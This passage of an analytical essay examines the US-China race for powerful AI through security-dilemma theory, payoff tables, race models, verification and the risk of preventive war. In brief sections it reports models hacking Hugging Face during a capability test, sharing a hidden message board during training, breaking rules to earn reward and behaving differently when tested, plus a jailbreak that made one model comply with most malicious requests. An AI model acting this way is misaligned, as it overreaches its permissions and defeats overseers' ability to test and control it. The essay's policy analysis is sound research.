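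A legislature is safer because its members belong to rival parties and would find it hard to agree on a coup. It is too slow to direct AI systems from day to day, but it can decide who is allowed to. Congress did something like this in 1946, when it gave control of nuclear technology to a civilian commission and set up a joint committee to oversee the commission, though the president alone still decided whether to use the bomb. A law about AI could require several officials from different branches to approve any military deployment at home, and require the systems to refuse orders that lacked that approval. Such a law would have to pass before the systems existed, since a president who already had them could ignore it.

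A coalition of democracies would most strengthen the claim about domination abroad. Its members could object to one another's plans, and more of the world's people would have a government with a say in how the coalition used its AI. If one member slid into autocracy, the others might also be able to stop it. But these checks work only if the allies control part of the AI themselves. If every frontier model runs in American data centres under American orders, Washington can cut off their access.

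Some other democracies have leverage for now. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that American laboratories use. In return for continued supply, their governments could ask for something such as copies of the best models running on their own soil. They would have to ask early, because once the United States had a decisive advantage, it would no longer need their agreement.

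## How each side's fear feeds the other's

An official in Beijing who read the case for a democratic lead could accept most of its reasoning and conclude that China must build powerful AI before the United States does. If China then sped up in response to an American push, premise 6 would be much harder to defend.

### The argument as seen from Beijing

The Chinese Communist Party fears that a hostile United States will get powerful AI first, use it to end the Party's rule and dictate terms to China.

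| Premise | Beijing's version | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States could be first | Better than the original, since American models were four to nine months ahead in 2026 |
| 2 | Being first is decisive | Unchanged, because it concerns the technology and not its owner |
| 3 | The United States would use its advantage to end the Party's rule | The harm is different: the Party fears losing power, while proponents fear that it will keep power for ever |
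| 4 | The United States would impose its terms on China | Well, since American proponents have already proposed some terms |
| 5 | A Chinese winner would act differently | Well as a claim about the Party's interests, badly as a claim about what is good for the world |
| 6 | Pushing for a Chinese lead lowers total risk | Unchanged, and just as much in need of support |

The Party doesn't need the moral version of premise 5 in order to race, since self-interest is enough.

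Chinese official documents support parts of this version. In *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of using its technological monopoly to hold other countries back, citing, among other examples, US pressure on Japan's chip industry in the 1980s. It also accused Washington of instigating "colour revolutions" against foreign governments. *China's National Security in the New Era*, a government white paper of May 2025, treats the security of the Party's rule as fundamental and accuses hostile forces in the West of containment and infiltration. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and named the chip shortage as an obstacle.

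These documents are partly propaganda, and none of them argues that American superintelligence would bring down the Party. Their complaints are about chips, containment and subversion, so Beijing's version of the argument still has to be inferred. But a government that already believes the United States is trying to weaken it would be easy to persuade that American superintelligence could bring it down.

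Some Chinese specialists have drawn a different conclusion. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, argued in February 2025 that the two countries could keep AI under control if they worked together. Chinese strategists also write about "asymmetric strategic stability". Katzke and Futerman explain that this stability relies on each nuclear power remaining vulnerable to the other. An American project that could make the United States invulnerable would threaten it, even if Washington never intended to attack.

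### How calls for a lead sound to their target

Anthropic wants democracies to have a "commanding lead" by 2028, and calls a lead a prerequisite for "favorable terms with authoritarian states". It also says it hopes for peaceful relations, respects the Chinese people and is worried only about powerful authoritarian governments. Even if this distinction reassures Chinese engineers, it is unlikely to reassure Party officials, because they work for one of the governments Anthropic is worried about.

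Amodei's language is more alarming from Beijing's point of view. He has called for military superiority, for intelligence services that "disrupt and degrade" autocracies from inside, and for an "eternal 1991". Americans see 1991 as the year the Cold War ended well, but the Chinese Communist Party sees it as the year the Soviet party lost power and its country broke up. In a speech to officials that leaked in early 2013, Xi Jinping complained that nobody in the Soviet party had been man enough to resist. Katzke and Futerman cite "eternal 1991" as a phrase that gives China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security.

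Suppose the head of a Chinese AI company that supplied the Chinese armed forces called for a commanding lead over the United States, military superiority, and covert action to weaken the American government. Few people in Washington would see this as defensive, even if the executive sincerely believed it was.

Proponents can answer that the Chinese Communist Party accused the United States of subversion long before anyone wrote essays about superintelligence, and would continue if the essays stopped. That is true, and it limits the harm the essays can do. But the essays come from the head of a company whose models the American government has used for intelligence work, and any official in Beijing who wants a crash programme can quote them.

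American capabilities also cause alarm by themselves. After Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun".

### Jervis's two variables

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) how states that only want to be safe can still frighten each other into an arms race. One state arms to protect itself, its neighbour feels less safe and arms too, and both may end up poorer and in more danger. The severity of the problem depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage, and on whether a state's defensive steps look different from offensive ones. A fortress is clearly defensive, for example, but a tank division can defend or attack.

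| | Defensive steps look different | Defensive and offensive steps look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Defence has the advantage | Jervis calls this "doubly stable": states can be safe and can show that they mean no harm | States still worry about each other, but each can usually protect itself without threatening the rest |
| Offence has the advantage | Peaceful states can show their intentions, and an aggressor's preparations give it away | "Doubly dangerous": a state has to threaten others to be safe, and nobody can tell why it is arming |

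The second variable is easier to judge for AI, because one general-purpose model can look for new medicines, write software and plan attacks. According to Anthropic, the Chinese armed forces use commercially developed DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A data centre training a medical model looks the same from a satellite as one training a model for drones. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way they count aircraft or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

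It is less clear whether offence has the advantage. Some analysts expect AI to help attackers, for instance by making it easier to invent biological weapons. Earlier evidence suggests it will probably remain easier to hide a few nuclear weapons than to find them all. In cyberspace, Mythos Preview can find software flaws and combine them into an attack, but it also helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Whoever has such a model first gains an advantage, which gives even a purely defensive government a reason to want a lead.

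Governments also act on their beliefs about the balance between offence and defence, which may be wrong. Before the First World War, European general staffs believed that attackers had the advantage, but in trench warfare defenders did. If leaders in Washington and Beijing believed that being first is decisive, they would behave as though offence had the advantage, even if premise 2 were false.

A lead is an unusually bad thing for both sides to want because, unlike good defences, only one of them can have it. If each feels safe only when it leads by at least 12 months, they can't both feel safe. If each instead feels safe as long as it is no more than 12 months behind, both feel safe whenever the gap is a year or less, which would include the gap measured in 2026.

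Washington sees chip controls as defensive because they threaten nobody and add nothing to American military power, but Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold back its whole economy, including its hospitals and factories. Fixing software flaws and protecting one's own nuclear forces are easier to recognise as defensive. Rendall and colleagues suggest another such step, sharing methods for keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen or accidentally launched Soviet weapon could have killed Americans. The comparison is imperfect because methods that make AI obey its developers would also help a dictator who wanted an obedient police force.

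### Four payoff tables

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the choice between racing and holding back in four payoff tables, each a revision of the one before. Both countries face the same payoffs, and higher numbers are better.

| Version | Racing alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| With the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
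| With a decisive advantage less likely | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The case for racing has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the country gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country therefore races regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both get 2 when they could have had 3 by holding back. Including the dangers of a race lowers the payoff from mutual racing to 1, which leaves both countries worse off, but each still races because 1 is better than 0.

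Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that even a country that raced alone might not gain a decisive advantage, and they reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only of strict dominance, which requires racing to have a higher payoff whatever the rival does. Racing now has the same payoff as holding back if the rival holds back, and a higher one if the rival races, so it is still weakly dominant. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p) for racing and 3p for holding back. The difference is 1 − p, so a country would have a reason to race unless it was certain that its rival would hold back.

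In a true trust dilemma, each country does better when both hold back than when it races alone. The last version meets this condition because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff of mutual restraint to 5. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 1 + 2p for racing and 5p for holding back, so a country should hold back if it thinks p is above one third. The exact threshold means little, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes.

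The result depends mostly on raising that payoff from 3 to 5, which assumes that cooperation succeeds. The extra value comes from joint safety research, lower tension, more time to solve technical problems and similar benefits. Two countries that merely held back, with no inspections and no joint work, would get much less of it, and racing might still be the safer choice for them. The last table is therefore good evidence that a working agreement could hold, but it doesn't explain how two suspicious governments would reach one.

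A trust dilemma could also arise without such large benefits from cooperation. A country that races alone may lose control of its AI too, though it has more time to be careful than a country with a rival close behind. If this danger cut the payoff of racing alone from 3 to 2, mutual restraint would be better even at its original value of 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also leave aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. If mutual racing were worth −1 for that reason, each country in the last version would do best to hold back, whatever the other did.

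### A trust dilemma from the proponents' own premises

Katzke and Futerman reach the trust dilemma by accepting two assumptions that they think the case for racing needs: superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that anything able to defeat a great power's army could also destroy the country that built it if that country lost control of it. A rival facing permanent defeat would have reason to attack before the project was finished, and whoever commanded the AI could overthrow their own government. A state that wants to survive should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

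In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, a country gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough, because both sides have so much to gain from restraint.

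They also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. The United States should then go ahead, because that is the smaller risk. But if an agreement with inspections would cut the chance of a secret Chinese project to 5 percent, it should hold back. The American choice therefore depends on how much an agreement would change China's behaviour.

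This argument works against anyone who believes that superintelligence would be all-powerful but can't explain how to control it. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who expects a country with a two-year lead to use part of that time for safety. If he is right, a country does better by racing alone than by joining in mutual restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma after all. The argument also assumes that states care mainly about survival, which may not be true. A government that wanted to dominate the world, or to free it from dictators, would value winning alone more highly.

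The two governments may disagree about which game they are in, and a race will start if even one of them believes it is a prisoner's dilemma. If Washington believes this, it will race, and Beijing's best reply is then to race too, even if it would gladly have held back in return for American restraint.

### Can talk of a race cause one?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this danger a self-fulfilling prophecy. A country that races gives its rival more reason to fear defeat, and may also persuade the rival that mutual restraint was never possible. In the trust dilemma with a threshold of one third, for example, a government would hold back if it saw a 40 percent chance that its rival would do the same. A few belligerent speeches might lower that estimate to 30 percent, and the government would then race.

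Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which Rendall and colleagues compare to earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from competition, and exaggerated foreign threats.

There is some evidence of a reaction in China, but it isn't strong. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they may buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Export controls give China an obvious motive to do so, but they can only have strengthened an ambition that is years older. The United States hasn't raced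 consistently either, since it has licensed H200 sales to China. The prophecy has only partly come true, and a different policy could still make a difference.

### What proponents reply

One reply is that even when two fears are similar, one can be much more justified than the other. A Chinese dissident who fears permanent repression has a much stronger moral claim than an official who fears losing power, and many Chinese people might welcome an end to the Party's rule. This is a fair objection to treating the two versions of the argument as morally equal, but it doesn't help predict what Beijing will do, because an unjustified fear can lead to an arms race as easily as a justified one.

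The reply is stronger when it concerns intentions. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis distinguished conflicts caused by two frightened states misreading each other from conflicts caused by one state's aggression. Reassurance helps in the first case but invites attack in the second, as Britain and France learned from Hitler. If the Party plans to dominate other countries, American restraint would give it an opportunity to do so. The evidence discussed earlier suggests the Party's aims are more limited, but it can't rule out such a plan.

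Another reply is that China would not match American restraint. Anthropic points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures suggest that American companies can't assume others will copy their caution, but they mostly concern misuse by customers and don't show how Chinese leaders would treat an agreement on superintelligence.

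Anthropic concludes that talks with China are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large lead. A stronger country can offer and threaten more, but a government that is far behind has good reason to refuse an agreement that would keep it behind, as the Soviet Union did when it rejected the Baruch Plan. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety when the American lead was well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

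Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They deny that any country is in that position, because a country that holds back can still use deterrence, sanctions or offers of cooperation to influence its rival.

### The US-China talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing agreed at a summit in May to start a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). They held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, described the summit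 as producing no major breakthroughs.

The AI channel is meant for warnings about serious incidents. Two days before the next summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

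Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. Trump opposed global AI rules at the meeting, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi may be sincere, but a country that is behind also has a selfish reason to favour rules that would restrain the country ahead. The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

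Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said in the same interview that American labs need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two governments were reassuring each other about accidents and automated warfare while still competing for the lead in AI capability, which each has most reason to fear the other gaining. None of the announced measures limits how capable either country's AI may become.

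### What verification could change

The agreement on human control shows why promises about AI are hard to trust, since no foreign observer can tell whether an officer approved a drone strike or software chose the target alone. The incident channel also depends on honesty, because each government decides what to report. Verification would give each side evidence that doesn't depend on the other's word. It would also affect Jervis's second variable by making restraint easier to distinguish from a secret race.

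Imperfect inspections could make an agreement stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a country that cheats gets the payoff of racing alone if nobody notices, and the payoff of mutual racing if its rival notices in time to respond. Under the payoffs in the original case for racing, cheating with a probability d of detection is worth 4 − 2d and keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice once d is above one half. If mutual racing is worth only 1 because of its dangers, the threshold falls to one third.

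But detection has to come early enough, as Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties implies. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance each month of discovering a secret project, they have a 72 percent chance of finding it within a year but only a 27 percent chance within three months. They could deter a project that needed a year to produce a decisive lead, but they would probably be too late during a fast intelligence explosion.

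Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about detecting a superintelligence project, because it would need huge data centres that satellites can see. They would add whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips, so that a cheater would have to defeat several safeguards at once. They also argue that such a project would look different from ordinary civilian AI. That is doubtful, because the most capable civilian models come from the same data centres, and the same companies use those models to develop their successors.

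Inspections create a further difficulty, because an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a country is keeping its word may also learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman, who take this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, suggest keeping military AI out of the data centres that inspectors visit. Even ordinary talks raise this concern. Former American officials told Chow that dialogue gives Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is a good reason for Washington to talk, but also for Beijing to be careful about what it reveals.

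Better algorithms will make monitoring harder, as Katzke and Futerman concede. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 100,000 chips and three months to train. If the compute required falls to a sixth each year, then after two years about 2,800 chips could do it in the same time, and a cluster that small is much easier to hide. Inspections of large data centres would therefore be most useful if they began soon, and they might give the two governments only a few years to find something that works better.

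## What racing adds to the risk of war and of losing control of AI

Racing for a lead in AI can do harm even if it succeeds. Developers who rush may build an AI that nobody can control, and a government that thinks it is losing may attack while it still can. Premise 6 depends on how large these two dangers are.

### How speed cuts into safety work

*Paths and waystations in AI safety*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, distinguishes a developer's capability frontier from its safety range. The frontier is the most powerful AI the developer has built or deployed so far. The safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely. The main task is to keep the frontier inside the range.

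Suppose the top of the range starts three levels above the frontier. Each month AI gains one level and safety research raises the top by half a level, so the frontier leaves the range after six months. It would leave after about ten weeks if a race sped up AI to one and a half levels a month and halved the progress of safety research. Nobody can measure AI on such a scale, but the example shows why modest changes in both speeds can remove most of the available time.

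Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for safety research, draw money and people away from it, and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work on it together. A race would also encourage secrecy, so fewer outsiders could point out mistakes. AI can do safety research too, so faster progress in AI can partly make up for the lost time. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), thinks this will help a lot, but that it still matters how much time the AIs have to do the research. Carlsmith works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity.

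### What models of a race predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of caution s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

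A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Someone who regards a Chinese victory as the end of human freedom puts e close to 1.

If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each does best to choose s = μ/(en), or full caution if that comes to more than 1. The paper also has formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. They give these chances of disaster, in percent:

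| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 15 | 30 |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and so does a higher μ, because skill then matters more than recklessness. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team that knows a rival is right behind it can see that a small cut in caution may decide the race, while a team that has no idea of its position has less to gain from cutting caution. The percentages mean little, since nobody knows the real values of e and μ.

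When all capabilities are known, the leader's caution equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity (e), up to full caution. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.2 gives caution of only 0.2, and a lead of 1 gives full caution. This is the proponents' argument in mathematical form, since a bigger lead makes the winner more careful. But the model assigns leads by chance before teams choose how careful to be, so no team has to skimp on safety to gain its lead. Critics fear that a real push for a lead would cause such skimping.

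*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck to the model. Two states compete, and the one with the higher score is more likely to win, but not certain to. If its score is higher by d, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. With d at 0.1, the chance is 62 percent if m is 5 and 88 percent if m is 20. A high m generally makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is then more likely to win it.

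Luck also affects whether a race is safer when states know each other's capabilities. In one example, when m is above about 6, the race is more dangerous if both states have this knowledge than if each knows only its own capabilities. Below that, openness is safer because a state that knows it is far behind may stop competing. The American and Soviet missile programmes of the late 1950s show the harm that secrecy can do. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, when it had 40, Washington discovered that the Soviet Union had only four.

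Emery-Xu and colleagues think races get more decisive as it becomes clearer what reaching the goal will take. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942, the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and they had stopped publishing. If AI follows this pattern, companies that were fairly careful in 2026 may be less careful when they are a few months from superintelligence.

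Two extensions of the model are relevant to a race between a democracy and an autocracy. If either state's AI can cause a disaster, not just the winner's, both states become less careful, because each state's own caution protects it less. And if autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, which the paper assumes rather than shows, a democracy takes more risks against an autocracy than against another democracy.

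A large lead could also make the follower more reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile or not very capable does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in earlier work by Stafford and others, a wider gap between the sides lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A follower that fears defeat and can't win by being careful has reason to take risks. A two-year lead might therefore make American companies safer and Chinese ones more dangerous, particularly if Beijing believed it was about to lose everything.

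### A lead as a safety margin

Proponents answer that a close race is the most dangerous situation and that a large lead is the way to avoid it. Aschenbrenner thinks that with a lead of two months, the United States would rush through its own intelligence explosion for fear of China's. AI would go from roughly human-level to vastly smarter within months, leaving no time to stop and think about important decisions. Both countries would meanwhile be inventing weapons that repeatedly upset deterrence. If the laboratories had also leaked their secrets, several rogue states might be close behind. He warns that even a narrow American win could leave the world on the brink of destruction.

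If the United States had a two-year lead in AI, it could use part of it to pause and make its AI safer. Anthropic agrees that caution is easier without a close rival. Carlsmith calls such a pause "burning a lead" and says it has a real advantage over treaties, because one cautious actor can do it alone and no international body has to take control of AI development.

The argument is sound if the lead exists, the leader notices the danger in time, and the leader is then willing to stop, but none of these conditions is easy to meet.

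The leader in AI can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts before rivals catch up. Carlsmith points out that this may not be much time if everyone is racing, even if they are racing to gain a lead that they can then use up by slowing down. The American lead in 2026 might have been shorter than the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner suggests.

Proponents measure the American lead over China, but each American laboratory's closest competitors are other American laboratories. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, which collects the arguments of August 2026, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond describes the companies as locked in a prisoner's dilemma with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. If OpenAI stopped for six months, Anthropic and Google could pass it while the United States stayed ahead. The country can therefore use its lead to slow down only if something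 makes the leading companies slow down together. Hammond suggests an industry agreement under the Defense Production Act, with antitrust exemptions, that would let companies share safety practices and coordinate delays. Such an agreement requires a government willing to coordinate its own companies, and it would be useful whether the lead was large or small.

A developer may not notice the danger in time. The evidence on alignment and monitoring in late 2026 is mostly discouraging. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October, report that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when doing so earns a reward in training. Frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result, so a good test score is weaker evidence than it looks. Hammond adds that METR, which tests AI models, could not measure how long models can work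 on their own beyond about 13 hours. None of this shows that a superintelligence would try to seize power. In a 2023 survey, a minority of AI researchers (40 percent) saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

Proponents' own arguments undermine the willingness to stop more than any other condition. If coming second means permanent tyranny, every month spent on safety brings that tyranny a month closer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would care about a safety regime, whereas the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI and shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned.

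If everyone slowed down together, a small reduction in the risk from misaligned AI would justify the delay. Carlsmith puts the average person's chance of dying at about 0.75 percent a year and the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, waiting another year would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. A leader that slows down alone must also consider that its rival might overtake it, so it needs a larger reduction to justify waiting, and the more it fears the rival, the larger that reduction must be.

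### Whether leading laboratories slow down

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had strong reasons to slow down. For months during training, its models had been able to use what was in effect a shared message board. OpenAI discovered this only after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI judged that a new model, Astra, had reached its "critical" risk threshold. It locked the model down and deliberately slowed development.

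OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would halt development at that threshold until strong safeguards were in place. But it showed no interest in an extended pause, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, still planned to release Astra soon. Astra was on the market by the autumn. Senator Bernie Sanders had written to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to demand that they stop developing AI, and had reminded them that all three companies had once promised to pause in some circumstances. Anthropic kept training stronger internal models.

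Anthropic showed a different kind of caution when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, which let them repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. The company lost sales by doing this, and it could do it only because it had a lead, since a rival with an equally good model could have released its own the next day. But Anthropic delayed only the release, not its research. A laboratory that keeps its best models to itself while training better ones is still racing, and fewer outsiders can examine what it has built.

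Many people in the industry would like to be able to slow down. The public letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the means to slow AI development if necessary, but not for an immediate pause. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed it, put the chance of an outcome roughly as bad as human extinction at about 40 percent, but warned that the number was little more than a feeling. Thomas wanted to use any extra time for outside audits, understanding how models work internally, and automating safety research. Amodei also called for a slower pace that autumn.

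So far, a leading laboratory has slowed down for a short time after a frightening accident, but no laboratory has given up months of its lead. OpenAI slowed down with Anthropic close behind it, which suggests that a short delay doesn't require a large lead. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving says he thinks the situation has become so dangerous that a company should stop even if it has to stop alone, partly because this would make it easier for the others to stop. Mowshowitz was not yet convinced, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks before.

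### A race that nobody wins

Max Tegmark objects that a lead is worthless if the winner can't control what it builds. In *The Hopium Wars: The AGI Entente Delusion*, he distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either finishes. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he thinks people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He also expects the entente strategy to make China race and to lead both sides to cut corners on safety. He proposes instead developing AI tools that people can control and requiring companies to prove the tools are safe before selling them.

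Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that people could lose control of AI, but they expect developers to solve the problem given enough time. The disagreement is therefore about how hard the problem is and whether a race leaves enough time to solve it. Tegmark is quite confident that it does not. If developers have a fair chance of solving the problem, it again matters who wins the race.

Some people who favour racing hope to build AGI in a sealed laboratory and test it thoroughly before letting it out. The Hugging Face incident counts against relying on this plan, because models much weaker than a superintelligence attacked another company during a test designed to measure how well they could hack.

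Others reply that China would build AGI even if the United States held back, so American restraint would achieve nothing. Carlsmith's example shows when this reply is right. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the rival is certain to rush, you should rush too, since that lowers the risk by 10 points and gives you the better outcome if everyone survives. But persuading the rival to go slowly along with you would lower the risk from 60 percent to 10. The numbers are invented, but with any similar ones, the United States would need very strong evidence that China will race regardless before acting on that claim. If AGI were sure to escape control, as in the purest form of a suicide race, the United States would gain nothing by racing even if China were certain to, because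 everyone would die whichever country built it first.

A person might also think permanent tyranny far more likely than loss of control, and so prefer to risk losing control. This position is consistent, and its strength depends on the two probabilities. Fear of tyranny alone can't justify it, because a country that fears its rival's AI still needs some way to control its own.

### Preventive attack

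Even a perfectly safe American project could lead to war. If the Chinese government expected to be helpless against the United States in two years but could still do great damage today, it might prefer a risky attack to waiting. Washington could promise not to abuse its advantage, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it had the advantage. States that feared such a shift in power have started preventive wars before.

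Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous" early on. He thinks a rival would be strongly tempted to disable the leader's data centres in the limited time before the lead became permanent. His proposed deal with China is partly meant to prevent such a last, desperate attack. But if the leader openly aims for a decisive advantage, the rival also learns that it has a deadline, and a pause for safety just before that deadline would give the rival more time to act.

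Such an attack seems unlikely for several reasons. Politicians who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will not go to war over it. Rendall and colleagues add that an attacker could not be sure of destroying the other side's programme, and that the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. Citing a 2025 working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of the RAND Corporation, they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, such as AI researchers' experiments in a data centre.

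The record of past arms races is also somewhat reassuring. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a 1997 study that found most arms races were associated with a higher probability of conflict, but those involving nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals were not. A competition between the United States and China would resemble these exceptions. However, no past arms race offered the winner a realistic hope of disarming everyone else.

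The danger of war could therefore rise suddenly. Rendall and colleagues think a government that could see its rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. In a formal model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, which Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, the estimated time until a country finishes a new weapon predicts preventive war better than whether the country is building one. Years of calm competition would thus be weak evidence that the last few months of the race would also be calm.

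Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, stress that the risk depends on what America's adversaries believe, because they may attack to prevent a shift in power that is not technically possible. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could protect itself by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other nations. It would be difficult to show this while campaigning for military superiority and an "eternal 1991".

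### Miscalculation and faster nuclear decisions

Countries can also go to war because both expect to win. Suppose two states each believe they have a 60 percent chance of winning a war over some prize. If each would suffer losses worth 5 percent of the prize's value in a war, each will insist on at least 55 percent of the prize in any settlement, and no settlement can give them both that much. If each would suffer losses worth 20 percent, each will accept 40 percent, and they can make a deal.

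Nuclear war would do far more harm than almost any prize could justify, so ordinary overconfidence is not enough to start one. Overconfidence becomes more dangerous if a government thinks AI has made its own country safe from retaliation. It is doubtful that AI could do this, as discussed earlier, but an unjustified belief that it had might be enough to start a war. AI makes such mistakes more likely because its capabilities are hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues add that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer networks. In a crisis, leaders would have to make sense of huge amounts of AI-generated data quickly, and some of it might be forged by a third party that wanted a war.

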